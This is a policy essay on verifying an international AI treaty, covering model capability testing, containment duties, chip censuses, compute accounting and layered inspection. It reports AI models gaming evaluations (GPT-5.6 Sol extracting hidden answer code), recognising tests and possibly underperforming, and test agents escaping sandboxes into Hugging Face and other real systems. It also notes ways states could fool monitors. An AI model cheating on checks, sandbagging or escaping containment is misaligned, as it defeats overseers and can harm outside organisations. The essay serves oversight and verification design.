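The arms-control scholar Nancy Gallagher argues that no instrument can determine whether verification is "adequate". *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out her position and applies it to AI. Technical evidence limits what a government can reasonably claim, because sensors have detection limits and evasion has drawbacks. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and they can exploit the uncertainty. Opponents of a test ban assumed that decoupling would be easy and treated any chance of it as disqualifying, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

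The example of A and B shows that much of the judgement is technical. Suppose A's sensors flag 12 suspicious sites in B each year, one of which contains a secret training run. That number is similar to the 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.75 that, by 1962, American officials expected in the Soviet Union each year. If inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a run when they see one, three visits a year catch it 25% of the time and seven catch it 58% of the time. On the earlier figures, B no longer gains from cheating once the chance of detection passes one third, so three visits are too few but seven are enough. If better sensors cut the list to six sites, three visits would also be enough, because they would catch the run half the time.

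The number of suspicious sites is a technical matter. The one-third threshold depends on what B's leaders want, which A can only guess. The threshold fits Gallagher's argument best.

Inspections are more likely to catch cheating that has to be repeated. A weapons programme may need several tests, and if three of 12 events were secret explosions, three random inspections would have a 62% chance of finding at least one. Khrushchev's offer was perhaps a better deterrent than it looked. AI negotiators can't count on repeated violations, because a cheater may need only one successful training run.

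There are objections to Gallagher's view. The Americans relied in 1963 on estimates that turned out to be badly wrong. If they had known that almost no Soviet earthquakes resembled a 5-kiloton explosion, the case for seven inspections rather than three would have been much weaker, whatever the senators' politics. The 1988 experiment also suggests that a shared measurement can settle an argument, although improving Soviet-American relations probably helped. A government that regards adequacy as purely political may also dismiss a real defect as an excuse. Daley accepts that some technical challenges to an AI agreement will expose real faults, while others will be attempts to kill it.

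Daley's solution is joint testing before positions harden. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Because that treaty has not entered into force, its on-site inspections have been carried out only as exercises. But Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) concludes that its sensors reliably detect all but the smallest nuclear tests in any environment. Daley admits that two decades is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of joint testing, which companies and independent scientists could begin unofficially.

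### What A and B should compare

The parties should first compare what each method can detect. Remote sensing may reveal a large data centre's power use, but not whether its chips are running training or inference. Inspectors with access to the machines can learn more, provided they know which building to visit. Remote sensing is therefore better for finding undeclared sites, and on-site inspections are better for checking what happens at declared ones. The nuclear powers came to divide verification between the two methods in roughly the same way.

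Fast detection matters more than it did in nuclear testing. A cheating run in the example lasts 90 days, less than half the notice period in the 1990 protocol. As Daley notes, inspectors who find a run only after its developer has copied the model provide information but no warning. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two per facility. At that rate, a run could easily fit between two visits. A and B would need either a permanent team, as at Votkinsk, or a continuous data link.

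Permanent inspection teams are expensive, especially if they include AI specialists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Sensors instead have a high initial cost. The United States spent about $0.7 million a year on seismology before 1960, and the recommended funding for research on seismic detection was $18 million, not counting test explosions. The added funding also produced much better science. An early estimate for 21 seismic posts in the Soviet Union was $1 billion to $5 billion, but officials later noticed that this included airfields and icebreakers.

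Visits are usually more intrusive than remote measurement. Moscow's fear of espionage was a large part of the 1963 dispute, and B will have similar worries about its designers' secrets. Remote data can reveal secrets too, so B would have to compare what each method discloses.

Deception can defeat either method. At Geneva in 1958, Western experts refused to rely on seismic stations run by the state under suspicion, because swapping a few wires would make the upward jolt of an explosion register as the downward jolt of an earthquake. A log of chip use written by B's own engineers has the same weakness. The 1990 protocol addressed this problem by letting the visitors install their own sensors and requiring each side to watch while the other handled the cables. A would want similar safeguards before it trusted a data link from B's machines, and B would want to know exactly what else the link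 could transmit.

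## Testing what an AI model can do

A and B limit the size of training runs, and an inspector can check that limit without testing the finished model. The two states will still want to test models, for two reasons. Before their technical body lowers the reporting threshold, it needs to know how capable a model trained with a given number of operations can now be. And if A promises to share a technology once it works safely, someone has to establish that it does.

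Suppose B declares a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which the treaty allows. Under an extra clause, A may test the resulting model on a simulated attack against a company's computer network. If the model completes the attack in more than half of its attempts, B must keep the model inside declared facilities.

### The steps of a test

1. B identifies the exact version. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, called checkpoints, and often keep adjusting a model after they release it, so one product name can cover several models. B's engineers calculate a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and A's inspectors keep the code.
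2. Both states agree on the tasks and tools. They decide which software will connect the model to the task, whether the model may write and run its own programs, how much computation it may use and how many attempts it gets.
3. B gives A's inspectors access to the model. If B has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, the inspectors also need a version without the refusals, because a refusal reveals nothing about ability.
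4. The inspectors run the tasks in a closed computer environment and record everything the model does.
5. They score the records under rules that both sides accepted beforehand, including rules for cheating and crashes.
6. They report the score together with the version, the conditions and anything they could not examine.

### Three forms of access

Inspectors could work inside the developer for months, visit and test the model in a secured room, or test it remotely through an interface. In each case, the inspected party can vary how much access they get. With black-box access, inspectors send requests and read the answers, as an ordinary user does. With white-box access, they can also examine the weights and the values computed inside the model, and can fine-tune it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a proposal that private auditors do the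 black-box testing and public bodies with security clearances do the white-box testing.

| Form of access | What inspectors can learn | Whether they can match the tested model to the one in use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the developer | How the model behaves during training and internal use, and how the company responds to warning signs | Usually, because they can follow a version from training to release |
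| Visiting team in a secured room | What one version can do, including with its refusals removed or after fine-tuning | Only if they can also check the servers that run the service |
| Remote access through an interface | How the model performs on the agreed tasks | Hardly, because they can't see which weights produce the answers |

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the fullest current example of a developer with evaluators inside it. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could bring on the other risks sooner. The Decoder reported that he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model, following the model of American aviation safety. Amodei based his case on Anthropic's own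 Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities he considered a risk to the financial system and critical infrastructure.

In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted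 text.

A treaty inspector could use most of these terms. The ban on seeing the architecture would hinder an inspector, because estimating the number of operations in a training run depends partly on knowing the model's design. Anthropic itself chose METR, and it gives other organizations less access. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

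OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the programme the company announced on 16 November is closer to a series of visits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations and provides for a secure environment on the company's premises. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from one of these organisations will work there for four months, examining whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

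These teams can see far more than an ordinary user. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code and training data among the things they may receive if an evaluation needs them. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. A state that promised "full access" in a treaty could narrow that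 promise in the same way, so the clause should list the rooms, records and people that inspectors may see.

METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of testing by remote access (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR send requests to the final version and to a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the raw text the model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

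If A's inspectors test the model through an interface, B could connect them to a weaker model than the one it uses. The inspectors could ask B's public service the same questions and compare the answers, but a harmless update would also make the answers differ. In a secured room, inspectors can calculate a hash of the model's weights themselves and later compare it with the hash of the files on B's servers, if the treaty lets them go there. The hashes will differ if B has compressed the weights so that the model needs less computing power, so B would have to show how it made the compressed copy. Inspectors stationed at the developer can watch its engineers make that copy. Even these inspectors would miss a better model at a site B never declared, so A has to rely on its checks on training to detect one.

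### Why the clause must fix the test conditions

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on a test called ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* traces the gap to the harness, the software that relays the game to the model and its moves back. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

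With the Standard harness, Astra's score also varied with the amount of reasoning, from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored above 96% at every setting.

Journalists soon compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. The proper comparison was with Astra's score using that same harness, 62.7%. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered, having published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) in July, about the effect of similar features on Sol.

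A and B would need both kinds of result. They should use the same plain software for each model to see whose is better, and the best software available to judge whether a model exceeds a safety limit, because an attacker would use the best. But inspectors who use B's software to get the highest score may learn less about how the model achieved it, just as ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's features preserve.

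The result can also depend on which version of a model is tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated attack called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint with the same name finished it in 6 of 10. Under the clause in the example, B could have released the earlier version but not the newer one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the shared name had misled people who compared Mythos Preview with its rival GPT-5.5, because some of their results came from the weaker version.

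Ten attempts are too few to prove that the newer version was better at this task. Two identical models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI had further evidence, since the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before.

The small number of attempts also makes A and B's pass mark less reliable. A model with a true success rate of 60% has a 37% chance of passing by succeeding in five or fewer of ten attempts. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 50 or fewer successes, that chance falls to about 3%.

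A clause should also specify how much computation the model may use in a test. AISI measures this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task for its shorter hacking tasks, which keeps results comparable over the years but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what the models can do. It allows 100 million in its network simulations and expects that scores would keep rising with more. If A and B agreed on a low limit, B's model could pass the test and still be dangerous in the hands of an attacker who could pay for more computation.

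METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three figures:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
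|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. If a treaty set a ceiling of 40 hours, B's lawyers would cite the first figure and A's would cite the last. Counting cheating as failure is sensible when testing whether a model can do honest programming work, but less so for a limit on hacking, because a model that finds a weakness in the test has shown some of the ability that worries the other side. A and B could require inspectors to publish every figure, repair the weakness and repeat the affected tasks.

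### Why a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent

If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack, inspectors still can't be sure that it will always fail. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would fail ten in a row about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, inspectors would need to see about 300 failures in a row. But an intruder with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

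More attempts won't help if the inspectors are using the model badly. Small changes in the wording of a request can noticeably alter a score, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might cause harm. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, nevertheless considers failures better evidence than successes. He thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, whereas one that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. This is reasonable if the test is easier than the real task and the testers have tried hard to make the model perform well. The second condition may not hold under a treaty, because B may prefer that the testers don't try very hard.

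Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and might then behave better than in ordinary use or do less than they can. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, but was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was fairly obvious. METR says it could become more worried by a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to escape detection.

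Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the risk that tests will miss some of a model's abilities as one reason to put outside evaluators inside companies. Embedded evaluators can test earlier checkpoints and compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in daily internal use. White-box access may also reveal abilities that a model's answers don't show. These methods make hidden abilities easier to detect, but they can't rule them out.

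AISI has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, would therefore shift the burden of proof to developers and require them to provide evidence of safety. Miotti and Wasil concede that developers can't yet fully explain how their models reach conclusions, so in practice this would mean a broader risk assessment. This makes "proven safe" a poor trigger for technology sharing between A and B. If the trigger named the tests, the conditions and the number of attempts, both sides could at least check whether it had been met.

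### Keeping a tested model contained

Tests of hacking ability can do real damage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed and entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported.

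A similar escape under a treaty could be much more dangerous politically. If B's model broke into a hospital in A during an authorised test, A's government might at first take it for a deliberate attack. The treaty therefore needs containment duties, and A and B could agree on these:

- The host disconnects the test computers from outside networks, and both sides check the isolation before each test.
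- The model attacks only copies of systems that the testers have built for the purpose.
- A person outside the test team watches the records as they come in and can cut the power.
- If a model gets out, the host warns the other state within an hour, preserves all the records and helps the victim to recover.
- The host is responsible for the isolation, and the visitors are responsible for any equipment or software they bring.

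The first duty makes remote access a bad choice for the most dangerous tests, because remote access needs a network connection. Inspectors should test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off in a secured room, and use remote access for less dangerous tests.

Isolation also makes tests less realistic. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the tests don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company. AISI plans to add defenders to its simulations, which would be safer than testing a model on a real network.

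The duties should apply to a developer's own tests as well as to treaty inspections. Apollo Research points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose in development long before the final version that outsiders usually test, so a clause limited to formal inspections would not have covered it.

### The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty centred on such tests. A developer could continue above a compute threshold only while public testing bodies judged the risk acceptable. They leave the choice of threshold to the national AI safety institutes. The earlier proposals they review would start regulation at between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, well below A and B's reporting threshold.

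The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with at least partial access to the models' inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards and gives evidence that the remaining risk is below a set level. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make sure the developer paused. Accredited private auditors would examine the company's security and management. Ideally, the rules would cover military as well as civilian models. The proposal describes American and Chinese membership as essential.

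Testing during development suits a treaty better than a single test before release, because a government can stop a project before the developer has the final weights. It also gives the institutes a great deal of discretion, because the proposal gives "unacceptable" no fixed meaning. A country's institute might keep finding that the country's most valuable model was acceptable. Scholefield and colleagues say that an international inspectorate might reduce suspicion between states, but they leave each government responsible for ordering a pause. They also accept that such a treaty may not become possible until the public has seen serious harm.

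### Who could do the testing

In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Scholefield and colleagues take this as evidence that public bodies can carry out such audits and share the results. But the two governments are close allies, both models came from American companies, and the exercise did not oblige either developer to stop.

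Cooperation would be harder between rivals. A national institute may be allowed deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the members of a treaty would have to accept each other's results. Each country would then depend on its rival's institute for the most important tests of the rival's models. It could ask for its own staff to be present, or prepare secret tasks for the rival's institute to run. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. An agreement with China would have to name the one whose results count.

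Testing a model thoroughly is expensive. ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings with both harnesses, and the costs it lists add up to about $360,000. If A tested ten of B's models a year this way, it would spend about $3.6 million on one set of games. Staff could cost more. If B has five leading developers and A places six inspectors in each, the number METR has at Anthropic, A would need 30 inspectors. At $500,000 a year each, the low end of the pay range for senior engineers at frontier companies, they would cost $15 million a year.

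Evaluators may also have a conflict of interest when the company they assess pays them. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide cites an open letter by a group of evaluators who argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A and B could avoid this conflict by paying inspectors from a common fund.

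The fund would also have to pay for new tests. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and the next models exceeded that trend. AISI's set of shorter tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If a treaty fixed its list of tasks in 2026, the scores might no longer distinguish strong models by 2027. The technical body should therefore replace tasks regularly, and run the old and new ones on the same models so that it can compare scores across years.

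## Checking training runs and chips

To rule out an undeclared training run of 10^26 operations, A's inspectors need to know how many AI chips B has, where the chips are and what they have been computing. They also need a way to find chips that B left off its declaration. Inspectors have to identify the chips first, because they can only sample the activity of chips they have on a list.

### Counting the chips

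Advanced AI chips are easiest to trace when they are made. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the best chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Each machine fills containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. An inspectorate could post staff at the few factories that use these machines, record each chip's serial number, and use sales, customs and tax records to trace the chip to a data centre.

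The statistician William Fithian argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the later records are reliable too, because a business that hides $10 million of computer equipment from the tax authorities gives up a large tax saving. This gives businesses a good reason to report their equipment, but it wouldn't discourage a government from hiding chips it buys for a secret project.

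Chips and parts have already escaped export controls. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes how the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled restricted components before US controls took effect. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made more than three million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules. A treaty with declarations and factory inspectors should work better than controls that China never accepted, but its first census would still have to account for these older parts.

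The census has to be very accurate. The forbidden run in the example needs 32,000 chips, or 1.6% of B's 2 million. If A's estimate of B's stock is 3% too low, B could have 60,000 chips that A doesn't know about, almost enough for two such runs. Outside estimates are much rougher. The Institute for Progress, cited by David Feith in a Hudson Institute analysis, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. That is a range of 98,000 chips for one company, and a B300 is considerably faster than the chips in the example.

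Broken chips cause a similar problem. Suppose 2% of B's fleet fails each year and B reports 40,000 chips as scrapped. Unless inspectors watch B destroy them, A can't tell whether they were scrapped or hidden.

### Locating them

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could establish where chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Both governments could start this almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the report. Each would have to let the other's inspectors in.

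Alternatively, the chip can report its own location. Servers at known places send it a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the signal must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Several servers can narrow the location down to a region. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, so that another computer can't answer in its place. If B's engineers extracted the key, they could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. MIRI notes that chipmakers did not design current chips to withstand an attacker with a state's resources.

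American policymakers have become interested in this method for catching smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, would require location checks on exported data-centre chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also recommends such checks. A rough location is often enough to show that a chip has left the country it was sold to. It is less useful to A, which wants to know whether a chip is in the declared building or in an undeclared one 50 kilometres away. A would probably still need cameras and visits to find that out.

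Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for data centres. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which chips at many sites work on one model, so a state might not need a large, conspicuous building. The report gives groups of about 5,000 chips as an example of what could contribute to a large run. Inspectors also have an obvious place to start in the narrow chip supply chain, whereas a search for secret buildings has to cover a whole country.

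### What the declared chips are doing

The main method is compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors confirm that the register is accurate, and the operator shows that too little chip time is left over for a violation. Over 90 days, B's 2 million chips provide 180 million chip-days, and the forbidden run uses 2.9 million of them. If B can account for only 95% of those chip-days, the remaining 9 million are enough for three such runs. B has to account for more than 98.4% to rule out even one.

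Inspectors can confirm an entry in several ways:

- **Repeating part of the job.** The operator saves the code, the data and occasional copies of the weights. Inspectors repeat a short stretch of the job and compare results. They need a computer that both states trust with these secrets, such as a neutral data centre.
- **Network taps.** A tap is a device that copies the data passing along a cable. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, while a chatbot service mostly sends text in and out, so the traffic helps inspectors to distinguish the two.
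- **Power and other physical measurements.** Meters record how much electricity the chips use from moment to moment, which gives an independent estimate of how much work they did.
- **Records signed by the chip.** The chip logs its own activity and signs the log with its private key. This could be the most precise evidence, but only if the chip starts with approved software and nobody can alter it afterwards.

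Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify a job from its power use alone if a state tried to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then measure the power use of some known jobs and compare other jobs with them.

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by letting a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allowing only a slow connection to the outside. The connection would be fast enough to carry questions and answers but too slow for the updates in a distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because it requires only small changes to existing equipment and no access to B's code. It wouldn't suit the data centres where B does its permitted training, so inspectors would need other methods there.

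*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a more recent design that combines taps with random sampling. The taps capture evidence of everything the chips process. The host commits to these records, for example by giving inspectors a hash of each one, before anyone chooses which to examine. Inspectors then select records at random and examine them on computers with no outside connection. The host can also be required to wipe the chips' memory at intervals, which removes unfinished, undeclared work. The same design can check other rules, such as a requirement that a data centre run only approved models.

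### How many checks are enough

Suppose B carries out the forbidden run on 32,000 of its declared chips. Inspectors choose a chip and a moment at random and establish what the chip was doing. Each check has a 1.6% chance of landing on the forbidden job. Inspectors need 186 checks for a 95% chance of finding the job at least once, because the chance that all 186 miss it is 0.984^186, or just under 5%. If they recognise the job only half the time when they land on it, each check has a 0.8% chance of success and they need 373 checks.

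| Forbidden job | Share of declared chips | Checks needed if inspectors always recognise it | Checks needed if they miss it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 90 days, 32,000 chips | 1.6% | 186 | 373 |
| 10^26 operations in a year, 8,000 chips | 0.4% | 748 | 1,497 |
| 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, 3,600 chips | 0.18% | 1,663 | 3,328 |
| Any run on undeclared chips | 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

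The third row shows the reporting line that A and B would need after two years if training efficiency tripled every year. Checking would then cost about nine times as much, even though B's fleet would be the same size.

A may not need a 95% chance of catching B. On the earlier figures, B no longer gains from cheating once its chance of being caught passes one third, which takes 26 reliable checks, or 51 that miss half the time. But the extra checks are a small burden compared with the harm A could suffer by misjudging what B's leaders want.

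The calculation assumes that the run uses the same share of chips throughout the sampling period, and that B can't predict which records inspectors will choose or alter those records afterwards. If inspectors spread 186 checks evenly over the 90 days, they make about two a day and have an even chance of catching the run within three weeks. If they make all the checks at the end, they have the same 95% chance overall of finding the run, but B already has the weights.

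Errors also have to be independent, because 373 checks are no better than one if a particular disguise fools the inspectors every time. The calculation leaves out false alarms. A test that wrongly flags a permitted job 1% of the time would produce about two false alarms in 186 checks, so inspectors would need a second, more careful test before accusing anyone.

### Looking for undeclared sites

If B keeps the 32,000 chips in an undeclared building, A has to find it. The site would use about as much electricity as a town of 32,000 homes. Satellite images might show the construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Grid data, if A can get it, could reveal the load. But a metals plant also uses a lot of power, and B could split the chips among many smaller sites.

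A secret run needs engineers, technicians and guards, any of whom could report it even if instruments can't detect it. Suppose 200 people know about B's run and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. With 20 people, it is about 10%. These guesses are hard to improve because nobody can measure the loyalty of people in a secret programme, and B would choose them carefully.

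Some writers think governments could already rely largely on human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the equipment. It compares an unapproved training run with a plane trying to take off without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is reasonable for declared sites, but in the reader discussion under *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, one commenter objected that a classified site wouldn't be visible to inspectors. Another replied that tracking the chips would keep significant numbers of them out of such sites. A and B would therefore depend on the census again.

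### Six layers of verification

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues surveyed ten verification methods and grouped them by whether they need little or no access to the other country, permission to enter it, or rules about its hardware. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because most of its methods reappear in later work, which focuses on how to combine them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to be able to verify compliance without the others. The paper divides the task into four parts: confirming how declared models were produced, confirming that those models have the required properties, accounting for all the computation at known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. It covers activities that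 use thousands of chips for several months, which is about the size of the run in the example.

| Layer | How it works | What it can still reveal if another layer fails | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Detailed activity that B left out of its declarations | Some versions are common, but not ones that would resist a state |
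| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips | A job missing from a compromised chip's log | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computation, and trusted computers repeat samples of declared jobs | Work that appears in neither the chips' logs nor the network data | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers |
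| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A site with no taps or sensors | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | A false declaration that no whistleblower reports | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and access to computer systems | A violation in a country that refuses inspectors | Exists, but other states can't easily check the findings |

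Having several layers helps because their errors may differ. If three layers each have a 30% chance of detecting a violation and fail independently, together they have a 66% chance. This improvement disappears if the layers share a weakness. For example, taps and meters in declared buildings both miss any site left out of the census. Staff and intelligence agencies have a better chance of finding such a site.

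Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The necessary work includes comparing a finished chip with its published design, so that neither state has to trust the manufacturer, and building enclosures that reveal tampering. The evidence is also preliminary, as the paper drew on 18 expert interviews and a literature review and had not been formally peer reviewed.

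Scher and Thiergart reach a similar judgement about what is ready. They expected most of their mechanisms to need years of research, but thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor, to be attached to existing chips, in less than two years. They differ more from Baker and colleagues on what to do in the meantime. Baker and colleagues want redundancy, so that no single method has to be perfect. Scher and Thiergart emphasise access more, arguing that inspectors inside data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. This could suit A and B at first, provided B's generals can accept the inspections.

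*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is somewhat more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. That effort has begun, but the results are still limited. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company building verification tools, lists parts that various schemes still need, including taps, power monitors and ways to prove that a memory is empty. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is more sceptical. Its author knew of no prototype that performed well enough to give confidence that checks on inference would slow training substantially.

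A and B could begin with factory records, a physical count, cameras, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. They could test taps and sensors at a few sites during the first year and add them at more sites if they worked. Until then, the 373 checks in the example would be only a goal, because inspectors don't yet have a check that reliably works half the time against a state trying to defeat it.

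### The hardwired pause

Much of this difficulty arises because the same chip can train a model or run one. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which might last ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which could run existing models efficiently but would be impractical for training new ones.

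Training requires some operations that inference doesn't, such as working out how to adjust each weight after an error. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, a co-author, said in the Nautilus interview that an inference-only chip would restrict those operations. The chip's makers could also set it to run only models that had met agreed safety standards.

The most extreme version has one model built permanently into its circuits. The Canadian company Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1, which contains Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B. The newsletter article *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, though nobody had published an independent test. The chip also has a small rewritable memory for adapters, which are extra sets of numbers that modify the model's behaviour, so inspectors would still have to decide which modifications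 to permit.

Such chips would simplify checking, because inspectors would confirm the design at the factory and then make sure nobody had altered or replaced the chips, rather than sampling what each one did. Suppose B replaced three quarters of its fleet and kept 500,000 training-capable chips. The forbidden run would then occupy 6.4% of the chips that still needed sampling, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding it with 46 reliable checks instead of 186. A and B could do this without a complete pause, since their treaty allows declared runs below the ceiling.

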